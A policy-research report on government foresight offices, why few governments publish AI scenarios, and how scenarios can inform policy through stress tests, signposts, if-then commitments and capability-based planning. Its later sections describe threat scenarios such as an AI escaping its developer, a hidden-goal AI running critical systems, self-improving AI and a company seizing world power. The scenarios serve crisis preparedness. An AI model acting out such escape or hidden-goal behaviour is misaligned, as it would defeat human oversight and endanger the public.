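The School of International Futures study, which the British government commissioned in 2021, is the most direct attempt to find out what makes foresight last. The researchers listed 16 governments and the European Union, and rated candidates from 1 to 5 on similarity to Britain, amount of foresight activity, influence on policy, and willingness to try new methods. They chose Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They then reviewed the literature, interviewed people in each system, and held a workshop with more than 30 experienced practitioners.

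They found no single recipe, but grouped the helpful features under four headings:

- **Culture and behaviour:** foresight staff involve policymakers in the work and help with their short-term problems too.
- **Processes:** the government produces a few large, regular reports and uses laws and other formal requirements to encourage long-term thinking.
- **Structures:** a central unit sits near the head of government, with further capacity in ministries, parliament and audit bodies.
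- **People:** the civil service trains and rewards staff for foresight skills, and senior champions defend the work.

These features could plausibly help foresight last, but the study can't show that they do. The researchers chose countries partly because foresight was active and influential there, and did not compare them with a matching group of closed offices. For example, if nine out of ten surviving offices and nine out of ten closed ones had reported to the head of government, that feature would do little to explain why some survived.

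The evidence of success is also thin. Canada's foresight unit, for instance, uses its continued existence as one measure of its influence. Most of the interviewees and workshop participants worked in foresight, so they had reasons to think well of it.

### Do these features explain the American closures?

The American closures supply some of the missing comparison. The table sets them beside the systems in Singapore and Finland.

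| Office or system | Access to power | Regular major report | Funding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Served Congress, with both parties on its board | No | Regular budget | Closed in 1995 |
| Office of Net Assessment | Director reported to the defense secretary | No public one | Regular budget | Closed in 2025, then restored in reduced form |
| Strategic Futures Group | Part of the intelligence director's organisation | Yes, every four years | Regular budget | Abolished in 2025 |
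| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Part of the Prime Minister's Office | Helps prepare the National Scenarios | Regular budget | Still open |
| Finland's foresight system | Prime Minister's Office, ministries and parliament | Yes, every electoral term | Regular budgets and an independent fund | Still active |

Access to power does not explain why some offices last and others are closed. The Office of Net Assessment's charter, the Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2020), had the director report directly to the defense secretary. A 2014 law also let the office send the secretary its assessments without any other official's approval, but it did not stop him from closing the office. Access probably does make an office more influential, as the School of International Futures found, but an office that depends on one powerful reader is at risk when that reader is replaced.

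Legal mandates have a similar weakness. The Office of Technology Assessment's mandate did not protect its funding, and nobody enforces the House rule that requires committees to do forecasting. A legal duty is more useful if a court, auditor or parliamentary committee will notice when officials ignore it.

Regular reports can also provoke political opposition. Because analysts timed *Global Trends* for incoming presidents, a new administration could receive a report written while its opponents were in office. In Finland, the sitting government submits the report to parliament in its own name, which gives ministers a reason to defend it.

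A foresight office is more likely to last while it has a champion. Marshall led his office for 41 years, during which it survived a proposed budget cut in 2013. The School of International Futures warns that relying on one person makes a system fragile. But Marshall's office lasted ten years after he left, so his departure can't fully explain its closure.

All three closures came within nine months of a change in party control, of Congress in 1995 and of the White House in 2025. But such changes don't usually close foresight offices. The Office of Net Assessment had survived seven earlier changes of party in the White House, and *Global Trends* had survived four. Trump's first administration kept both and reissued the Office of Net Assessment's charter in 2020. The 2025 closures therefore depended a lot on who was in charge, which can't be predicted from an office's features.

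### Why Singapore and Finland kept theirs

Peter Ho held senior posts across Singapore's government over 34 years and promoted foresight in all of them. The School of International Futures reports that the country's civil servants learn foresight early in their careers, that related skills count towards promotion, and that officials get more training as they rise. Many of the people who could close the Centre for Strategic Futures have therefore used its methods.

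Since 2010, Singapore's finance ministry has also had a foresight unit whose job is to build futures work into other ministries' budgets. This addresses a common problem for foresight offices, which have to justify their funding regularly even though any benefits may take decades to appear.

A deeper reason, according to one Singaporean interviewee, is that the country is small and depends on trade, so its officials have long feared that a change abroad could ruin it before they had time to adapt. A large country can withstand more surprises, or its leaders may think it can.

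Singapore is a poor test of whether a foresight office can survive hostile politicians. The same party has governed since 1959, so no new government has come in promising to undo its predecessor's work.

Finland is a better test because its foresight system has continued under prime ministers from three different parties since parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993. A prime minister who disliked the system could weaken the unit in the Prime Minister's Office, but officials in twelve ministries would still have foresight duties and parliament would still expect a report. Sitra, the public futures fund, has its own money, and Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have also set up large funds for long-term work. According to the School of International Futures, such funds can be more secure than a regular budget, though politicians can still cut them.

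Finnish governments are also coalitions, so parties that oppose each other in one election often govern together after another. A minister has less reason to treat the last report as an opponent's work if her own party helped write it. American officials could copy the division of duties between ministries and parliament, but coalition government would be hard to copy.

Finland's parliament has asked for the broad scenario work to move to the year before each election, a change that may soon show how much the timing of a report matters. If the work does move, future governments will inherit a report from their predecessors, as American presidents did with *Global Trends*.

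## Why do so few governments do this work for AI?

Governments have several plausible reasons for not studying where AI could lead, but no researcher has measured which of them matters most. Closures of foresight offices explain only a small part of it. Finland's foresight system is open and well supported, yet its main report treats AI as one topic among many. (It also isn't certain that so few governments do this work, since thirteen jurisdictions in the count remain unchecked.)

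A good explanation should be specific to AI. Foresight offices regularly study ageing and climate change, which are also long-term problems, so ministers' dislike of long-term thinking can't by itself explain why so few governments do this work for AI.

### Votes

Ministers may gain little by preparing for a problem that could arrive after they leave office. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's top adviser on AI, said in the March 2025 podcast interview *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* that his team had laid a foundation for something "that was not going to arrive during our time in office".

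The closest evidence on how voters respond to such work concerns natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether the president's party did better in counties where the federal government had spent more on disasters in the previous three years. They studied five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in nearly all of the 3,141 counties of the United States. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so counties that always flood or always vote Republican could not by themselves create a link between spending and votes.

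Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, which works out nationally at roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

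Preparedness was still good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The margin of error is wide, and the $7 figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13.

Voters also ignored collective relief, such as clearing debris, while rewarding direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. So they may care more about whether they personally receive money than about whether the government acts before or after a disaster. That is a problem for foresight offices, because their scenario reports don't provide voters with direct payments.

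Later research challenges the idea that voters don't want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Extra spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as extra spending on relief.

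Surveys can make people look more far-sighted than they are, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters approved 82% of state referendums on disaster preparedness, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. Only 11 were on preparedness, so the difference amounts to less than one referendum, but the results suggest that prevention is about as popular as other causes.

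Both findings could be correct. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had done, whereas real voters hear far more about relief after a flood than about a drain that prevented one. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), which describes research by Bechtel and Mannino, also attributes opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports that the American public is equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief, so some politicians may be responding to a preference that voters don't have.

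Electoral incentives probably discourage expensive preparations for AI more than studies of it. A unit like Policy Horizons Canada costs too little for most voters to notice. The British and Canadian governments have published AI studies even though their ministers face elections. Singapore's ruling party has been in power for more than 60 years and should have less to fear from voters, but the country's government has no known AI study.

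### Knowledge of frontier AI

Officials will struggle to write good scenarios about a technology they don't understand. Many governments lack the technical understanding to police AI and rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Companies also hold much of the evidence, including what their unreleased models can do and how much AI speeds up their own research. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that the International AI Safety Report 2026 repeatedly highlights such gaps in what different parties know. Most governments would have to get this information from foreign companies, over which they have less power. In 2024, the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China produced 15, and Europe produced three, excluding those from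 Google DeepMind, which is based in Britain but American-owned.

Those figures appear in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). The report describes awareness of frontier AI as "uneven" across European governments and compares how well equipped several of them are to follow the technology.

| Government | Main body for advanced AI | Funding | National security work | Main weakness |
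|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | £100 million at first, £240 million more pledged in 2025 | Yes | None identified |
| EU | AI Office | €46 million at first | No, member states keep this power | Slow and inflexible hiring |
| France | INESIA, a group of existing institutes | Less stable than in Britain, according to critics | Yes | Possible rivalry between the institutes |
| Germany | None, but units in several ministries | Not given | Some units in defence and security bodies | No concerted effort to hire leading experts |

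At least 300 people work on AI policy and tracking AI developments across Britain's institute and technology department, according to estimates that Negele and colleagues collected. The institute can also pay and hire outside the normal civil service rules. These exemptions matter because, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, rigid promotion structures frustrate specialists, and long security checks can exclude experts who haven't lived in Britain for long. Name-blind recruitment, though well meant, can also make rare technical talent harder to spot.

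The European diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Staff numbers, budgets and mandates indicate whether a government has the means to understand AI well, but they don't measure how well its officials understand it. Negele and colleagues also relied mainly on publications in English, which limits how well they can judge what people know in Berlin or Paris. And CFG produces AI scenarios, so it has an interest in persuading governments that they need more of this work.

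Negele and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that ignorance is the root cause. They conclude that expanding this capacity depends more on political will than on the supply of talent. Many well-qualified German scientists work in Silicon Valley or for foreign AI institutes, and Germany could try harder to recruit them. If a government knows little about AI because it chose not to hire experts, that choice still needs explaining.

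A foresight office can also consult outside experts, as Britain's science office did when it drew on people in industry and universities for its first AI scenarios. Policy Horizons Canada published its insights even though some of the information was out of date. Lack of knowledge therefore seems more likely to make a study worse than to prevent it.

### Slow reports and fast technology

A foresight project can also take so long that the technology changes before anyone reads the results. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that policies take years to develop while AI changes in months. Its main example is the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass.

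The growth in AI's time horizon, meaning the length of task it can complete, shows how serious the problem could be. The table gives this growth over several periods, at the older and newer doubling rates that METR has measured.

| Period | Length | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rushed study (invented) | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
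| Finland's report, from its list of drivers to publication | 10 months | 2.7 times | 6.9 times |
| The first British AI scenarios, from the date on the report to publication | 15 months | 4.4 times | 18 times |
| The EU's AI Act, at a minimum | 36 months | 35 times | About 1,000 times |

An official may reasonably prefer not to start a report that they expect to look foolish on the day it comes out. But the AI Act is a poor comparison for a scenario report, because a law needs agreement from governments and parliaments and is hard to amend, while a scenario report binds nobody and an office can replace it within months. The work itself can also be quick. The Ottawa workshop took a day, and much of the delay to the first British scenarios came after officials had written them.

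Fast change is also one of the best reasons to use scenarios, since a ministry hardly needs them for a technology that will be much the same in ten years. Speed is a good explanation for why AI studies date quickly, but not for why a government would publish none.

### Talk of AGI

Officials may also have avoided the subject because it sounded like science fiction. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told an audience of AI specialists in May 2025 that many people, including some in the room, had once thought it dangerous to discuss AGI with the government because they feared that attention from Washington would make the risks worse. As a result, he said, many people in Washington either didn't know that AGI might come soon or discounted the possibility.

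Beall puts much of the blame on AI specialists who kept quiet, rather than on officials who feared for their reputations. He gives no example of an official whose interest in AGI hurt their career. Some officials probably did worry about this but have said little about it publicly.

Senior politicians and advisers have become more willing to discuss AGI. In early 2025, former White House officials and others told the host of New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* that AGI was a couple of years away. Later that year, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026.

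In September 2025, two American non-profits held a forum in the US Capitol where policymakers discussed the warning signs of AGI and what to do if people lost control of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* described the new minister, Kanishka Narayan, as familiar with the arguments about AI safety. Transformer may be more inclined than most outlets to welcome this, because its main funder also supports many organisations that work on AI risk.

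The timing of the published studies fits this change, since four of the five counted date from 2025 or 2026. But AI also improved greatly in those years, which would have given governments a reason to study it even if AGI had never been an embarrassing subject. Britain had already included an early form of AGI in its 2023 scenarios, and Policy Horizons Canada left superhuman AI out of the scenarios it published in February 2026, when the subject was supposedly respectable.

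The president of the Commission can also talk about AGI more easily than a junior analyst whose manager thinks it is nonsense. The change at the top may take years to reach the people who choose topics for foresight reports.

### Divided responsibility

In many governments, different offices work on AI and on the long-term future. Digital ministries write AI rules and strategies, safety institutes test models, and foresight offices study what society might look like in 2040. Each can easily assume that another is studying where AI could lead.

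Germany has AI units in the Federal Chancellery, five ministries and several agencies, according to Negele and colleagues. In the EU, several Commission departments share responsibility for AI programmes, while member states keep control of defence and intelligence. A study of advanced AI would need to cover all these areas, but it might not be anyone's job to start one.

Britain has the same division but overcame it by forming a joint team for the 2026 scenarios. Germany fits this explanation less well. Its research ministry has an AI unit and ran a foresight programme until 2022, so if the AI unit existed by then, the ministry housed both kinds of work at once. No set of German AI scenarios is known, although the count hasn't ruled one out.

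A powerful sponsor can help to connect the groups. Henry de Zoete was the British prime minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, and led the creation of the AI institute and the summit at Bletchley Park, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. The science office wrote its first scenarios for that summit, which gave officials an audience, a deadline and a reason to cooperate, though this doesn't prove that de Zoete asked for the scenarios.

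### Investment

A government that wants AI companies to build data centres in its country may not want to publish a report in which AI causes mass unemployment or escapes human control. Azin and Zandhessami found that national AI strategies emphasise growth.

There is little direct evidence that this has discouraged foresight. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in 2024 that governments should show "humility" towards technology companies that outspend the entire British state, according to PoliticsHome. Critics found this too deferential, but Kyle was talking about how to negotiate with companies, and nothing in his remarks suggests that ministers blocked or softened a study.

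Britain is also the clearest case against this explanation. It agreed a technology partnership with the United States that involves £31 billion of investment in British AI infrastructure. Less than a year later, it published a scenario in which an AI system with a hidden goal runs critical systems. Negele and colleagues even suggest that Britain's expertise helped it win the deal. Commercial pressure could still affect how a government words its scenarios or which ones it leaves out, and outsiders would rarely find out.

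### Four countries compared

If one of these explanations is the main one, it should distinguish Britain and Canada from countries that have capable foresight offices but no known AI study. Finland and Singapore are the most useful comparisons because both have taken foresight seriously for decades.

| | UK | Canada | Finland | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI study in the count | Yes | Yes | None known | None known |
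| Foresight system | Strong | Assessments conflict | Strong | Strong |
| Has the ruling party changed since 1993? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known occasion for studying AI | The 2023 summit | A meeting on national security | None | None |
| How AI and foresight specialists met | A joint government team | A think tank workshop and a project across departments | AI was one part of a general report | Not known |

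Foresight capacity doesn't explain the difference, since Finland and Singapore have at least as much as Canada, and elections don't explain it either. But in both Britain and Canada, an identifiable occasion brought AI specialists and foresight staff together. In Canada, Cass-Beggs, who helped to organise the workshop, already knew both fields.

This pattern is suggestive, but the reasoning is partly circular, because the Ottawa meeting was the study and so can hardly count as an independent cause of it. A similar meeting may also have taken place in Helsinki or Singapore without a public report.

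How an office chooses its topics may also matter. Finland's regular report covers the country's whole future, which leaves less time for a long study of one technology, while Policy Horizons can concentrate on a few subjects. Finland's strength in general foresight may therefore partly explain why it has no separate AI study.

Evidence from four countries is not enough to choose between these explanations, and several could be true at once. Researchers could test them better by searching all the unchecked jurisdictions in their own languages and asking foresight staff which AI projects they had proposed and who had turned them down. Lack of knowledge or divided responsibility would be more likely explanations if nobody had ever proposed a project, while politics or doubts about the value of the work would be more likely if ministers had rejected several.

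### Secret work

Governments may be doing more foresight on AI than they publish. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the AI institute works with national security agencies to identify and prepare for emerging threats, according to The Star. The institute has also advertised for staff to join a "strategic awareness team" that studies critical uncertainties about AI's path, tracks warning signs and writes briefings for senior decision makers, according to the advertisement quoted by Negele and colleagues. This is foresight under another name, and governments usually don't publish such briefings.

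But Britain also publishes scenarios, so its secret work doesn't help explain why other governments publish none. If a country has published nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is doing the work in secret or neglecting it. Hiring offers a clue, because serious secret work requires experts, and recruiting them leaves traces in job advertisements and budgets. Germany has made no concerted effort to recruit such experts, which is weak evidence that it has no large hidden programme. A few well-informed officials in an intelligence agency could still write good scenarios without anyone outside knowing.

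### Shared work

Small countries could reasonably leave this work to international bodies. AI companies sell much the same models in Helsinki and Lisbon, so separate government estimates of how capable those models will be in 2030 would be wasteful. The OECD has already published four possible paths for AI progress that any member can use. The International AI Safety Report gives countries a common summary of the evidence on capabilities and risks. Its 2025 edition drew on experts nominated by 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

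This is a good reason not to repeat the technical work, but shared reports can't replace national ones. The OECD paths contain little about jobs or who will own AI, both of which will affect countries differently. Finland's health ministry would have to work out for itself what AI means for hospitals in places with few doctors. Britain's health department spent considerable effort adapting even its own government's scenarios.

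If governments were relying on shared work, we would expect them to produce national versions of it or use it to test their policies. There is little public sign of that so far, though the OECD published its paths only in February 2026. Participation is also incomplete, as Germany does not take part in the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Negele and colleagues.

### Doubts about the value

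Some governments may have considered this work and decided it isn't worth doing. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that people treat AGI as AI's next big step with little proof beyond speculation about how large that step would be. An official who agrees would probably rather spend money on problems AI is causing today.

A person can take advanced AI very seriously and still not want the government to plan far ahead. Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. He also thinks a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public should want something before the government acts.

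Even officials who expect AGI soon may not know what to do with a study of it. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (March 2025) points out that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, but it isn't clear what this would mean in practice. A minister who gets an alarming scenario but no useful options has some reason not to request more such studies.

The International AI Safety Report describes a related problem as an "evidence dilemma". In Xavier's summary, a government that acts too early may lock in weak or badly designed measures, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. This is mainly an argument against acting too early, whereas a foresight study commits the government to very little and can help officials work out what evidence they are waiting for. Even a government that prefers to react may need plans, staff and legal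 powers in place to do so quickly.

Doubts about foresight in general also don't explain why AI gets less attention than other subjects. Governments commission scenarios about ageing and climate change despite little evidence that they improve decisions. Sceptics need a reason to treat AI differently, such as believing that very capable AI is decades away.

That belief has become harder to defend. Von der Leyen said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it in 2026. According to Negele and colleagues, AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The negotiators could not have known how quickly AI would improve, but a scenario with an earlier date would have let them check which parts of the seven-year budget depended on the 2050 date.

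## How can AI scenarios be turned into government decisions?

Officials can use AI scenarios to test policies, to agree in advance what would make them change course, and to work out which abilities the government will need whatever happens. Military planners, bank supervisors and Dutch flood engineers already plan this way. Mengesha and colleagues argue that nobody has seriously applied this approach to AI.

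### Testing one policy in five worlds

Suppose the British government wants to pay for 50,000 laid-off office workers a year to take a twelve-month course in managing AI agents. Income tax will fund the scheme, and ministers will call it a success if 60% of graduates find a job within a year that uses what they learned. They should set this target before the test, because people who design a policy can usually find a way to say it works.

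The Government Office for Science tells departments to ask what would help or hinder a policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to start, stop or adapt today. The scheme and verdicts below are imaginary, but the conditions come from the office's 2026 scenarios.

| Scenario | Conditions in 2030 | Does the scheme work? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI replaces mostly junior staff and creates few new jobs | No, there are too many graduates for the jobs |
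| Open Frontier | Big layoffs in technology and finance, few well-paid new jobs | No, for the same reason |
| Augmented Growth | Many new jobs in setting up and overseeing AI | Yes |
| Transformation Economy | New jobs need manual skill or human contact, and income tax revenue falls | No, it teaches the wrong skills and loses funding as demand grows |
| Take-Off | Overseers approve AI decisions they barely understand | No, people can add little to the work it teaches |

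The scheme works only in the most hopeful of the five scenarios, so a team that had planned for that future alone would have approved it. In the other four, there is too little useful work in managing AI, so the grant would help more people if they could also spend it on training for care or construction.

Even the improved scheme would probably miss its target in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, where only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. The rest would need income support, which the team designing the course doesn't control. The office asks teams to separate what they can do themselves from what they would have to persuade others to do.

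It also recommends testing plans against three types of shock. A policy might fail, for example because colleges can't find teachers who understand AI agents. A trend that ministers expect to continue might stop, or something unexpected might happen, such as an accident that leads banks to stop using agents altogether.

A stress test can't settle whether to go ahead, because ministers must still judge which futures are likely enough to spend money on.

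### Signposts

The right size for the retraining scheme depends on which scenario happens, so the government needs a way to tell which one is under way. It can use signposts, which are observable events that officials agree in advance will trigger a review. For this scheme, a signpost might be two quarters in a row in which more than 40% of laid-off office workers are still unemployed after six months. That would suggest the Transformation Economy scenario rather than Augmented Growth.

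Sarma and colleagues recommend different signposts for different policies. Security measures should respond to AI's demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Job programmes can respond to measured changes in employment and wages. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. But they warn that a government can't wait for job losses before preparing to respond, since retraining capacity and new benefit systems take years to legislate and set up.

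A signpost also has to come early enough to act on. Suppose the ministry expects heavy job losses once AI can complete month-long tasks (167 hours of skilled work) half the time, and colleges need 18 months to prepare. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, they will double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. The signpost would therefore have to be set at about five hours (167/32). Public models had passed that by February 2026, when the longest time horizon was 12 hours, so the colleges should already be preparing.

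This calculation is crude because METR mostly tests software work and employers take time to adopt new systems. If they took five years to adopt a new capability, the ministry could safely start much later. Still, a signpost set at the point where the damage begins would come too late for any policy that takes 18 months to set up.

Officials could also miss a signpost if they rarely checked for it. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI transformed the economy in the late 2020s. They suggest tracking several imperfect measures at once, including how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems, how much AI research it automates, and whether it raises productivity.

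### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies an event and what the government will do if it happens. For example, a government might decide that if a test shows a model can run a weeks-long cyberattack alone, the technology department will order the model's developer to restrict access within 48 hours. Officials don't have to predict when a model will be able to do this, but they need the test, the legal power and someone on duty to give the order.

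Mengesha and colleagues say the idea was first meant for countries, though AI companies have since adopted it voluntarily. The companies' thresholds differ widely, and outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one. Competition also discourages restraint. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take measures that others can verify.

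Governments have started to require reports of serious AI incidents. California's requirement took effect in January 2026 and the EU's in August 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws assume someone in government can investigate a report, contain the problem and repair the damage, but don't specify who will do it or how.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic responses would work. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers had expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, experts argue about whether AI has reached them, and the right response depends on the circumstances. They instead want concrete triggers for reassessing a plan.

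A reasonable compromise is to commit to the preparation and the review but leave the final decision open. A government could pass a law letting it close a data centre, name the official in charge, and promise a meeting within two days of a worrying test result. If the result turned out to be a mistake, it would not have closed a data centre that hospitals relied on.

### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments use capability-based planning, with a large set of AI crises, to choose which abilities to build first. Signposts and if-then commitments don't cover that choice.

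They divide the crises into four threat classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and accidents, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations of answers.

| Threat class | Questions that define the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI started to improve itself? |
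| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Do they have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological | Does someone intend the outcome? Do they have authority to use the AI this way? Do few or many have the AI? |
| Cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? Do few or many have the AI? Does the AI act without human approval? |

The team looked for one scenario for each combination and chose the most severe if several fitted. Working through the combinations prevents planners from writing eight scenarios about a crisis they already worry about. Eight scenarios in each of four classes should make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

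A capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing computing power or containing AI models that are already in use. The team listed 65. For each pair of capability and scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?

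The rater then scores effectiveness from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis). The rater also scores side effects from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger from the crisis).

Timing can change all of these answers, since shutting down servers an hour after an AI escapes is different from doing it a month later. Raters therefore go through the scenario step by step until they reach the first moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action would still reach its target. They write down their reasons before scoring.

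Finally, the government picks a decision rule. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. The "worst-case" rule counts the scenarios with the highest severity, 3 (a threat to humanity's survival), in which the capability is necessary and scores at least 2 for effectiveness.

Here is an invented example with three capabilities and four scenarios. It leaves out whether each capability is deployable, because neither rule uses that answer.

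| Capability | Hackers attack hospitals (severity 1) | Engineered disease (severity 2) | AI escapes its developer (severity 3) | Company seizes world power (severity 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble a crisis team | Effectiveness 2, side effects 1 | Effectiveness 2, side effects 1, necessary | Effectiveness 2, side effects 1 | Effectiveness 1, side effects 1 |
| Shut down data centres | Effectiveness 2, side effects 3 | Not applicable | Effectiveness 3, side effects 3, necessary | Effectiveness 2, side effects 2, necessary |
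| Make vaccines quickly | Not applicable | Effectiveness 3, side effects 1, necessary | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Shutting down data centres scores 3 for side effects in two scenarios because it would also cut off uninvolved businesses and hospitals. If a company seized power, the government could limit the shutdown to that company's own computers. Applying the two rules gives these totals:

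| Capability | No-regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble a crisis team | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Shut down data centres | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Make vaccines quickly | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

A government would start with the crisis team under the no-regret rule, or with the power to shut down data centres under the worst-case rule. Once the ratings exist, officials can try another rule in minutes.

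The example also shows that both rules can undervalue specialized tools. Vaccines are the most effective answer to the disease, but they never come first because the rules count the scenarios in which a tool helps, and vaccines help in only one. A government that followed the rules mechanically would end up with many tools that are fairly useful across the scenarios and few that solve a particular problem.

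### The pilot

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. Two forms of coordination, getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly all of the five rules they tried.

The exception was a rule that counts only scenarios in which a capability changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects. Under this rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing AI systems already in use qualified in nine (32%). Such coordination therefore seems to help a little in many crises but rarely decides the outcome.

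The raters judged that governments would have to prepare nearly all of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. The last two gaps are probably smaller because health and cybersecurity agencies already exist. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government that had built 11 of them might still fail.

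One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", needed none of the 13 emergency measures. The list may have left out a useful measure, or emergency measures may be the wrong way to deal with a race between countries.

The pilot is far too small to support its ranking. Fifty-two of the capabilities, or four-fifths, have no ratings, and any of them could belong at the top. With at most two ratings for each capability, nobody can tell how much experts would disagree. In the invented example, lowering two side-effect scores from 3 to 2 would raise the data-centre shutdown's count under the no-regret rule from one scenario to three, the same as the crisis team's.

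The agreement between the five rules is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all of them require an effectiveness score of at least 2. The team's capability definitions probably favour coordination too. "Mobilise institutions" is broad enough to help in almost any emergency, including a flood, whereas containing computing power is a specific task. If the team had split mobilisation into five narrower tasks, each might have ranked much lower.

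Mengesha and colleagues say their ranking is tentative. Their research team gave the ratings, and they had not coded the severity of the cyber scenarios, so the worst-case results may leave out a whole class of threats. In a full study, each rater would have to make 9,100 judgements, five for each of 1,820 pairs (65 × 28). The team tried using language models as raters, but someone would have to check the models' ratings against those of experts before relying on them.

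The method identifies what a government needs, but it doesn't check what a particular government already has. It also doesn't establish when officials should pay for a capability that only some futures require.

### National capability assessments

Britain already has a process that could help turn AI scenarios into government decisions. According to Mengesha and colleagues, its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time a team deliberately looked for flaws in the assessment. The Cabinet Office led it with support from the Government Office for Science, which also wrote the AI scenarios. That office could therefore help connect the two without a new agency.

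Deciding who is in charge would be harder. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that Britain gives each serious risk to a lead department so that the people with the most relevant knowledge run the response. That works well for floods, but an escaped AI system would involve several departments at once. The UK Government has a general framework for catastrophic risks, under which internal plans divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. Officials could write such a plan for AI now and soon test it in a shared exercise.

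In the 2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security developed a similar list, the Target Capabilities List, from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. If capabilities were scored by the share of scenarios in which they helped, one that helped only against terrorists could score up to 80%, while one that helped only in the other three scenarios could score no more than 20%. The planners gave terrorism most of the weight without having to estimate its probability.

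Any set of AI scenarios would have the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues avoid assigning probabilities, but they accept that their choice of scenarios implicitly gives some futures more weight than others. Scenarios can also become outdated. Nobody updated the ones behind the American list, and they continued to shape it long after the threats had changed.

### Proposals for new institutions

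In the most ambitious European proposal, Negele and colleagues call for the president of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on the EU's competitiveness. Someone with political authority and technical credibility would lead a small, independent team, finish the report within months, and present it to Europe's heads of government at a dedicated event.

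The report would cover how Europe can benefit economically without depending on others, how its societies can prepare for rapid change, and how to strengthen international rules. It would also separate what EU countries must do together from what each must do itself. Negele and colleagues prefer this to an immediate list of policies because Europe might invest too early in the wrong technology or fail to secure access to systems it needs.

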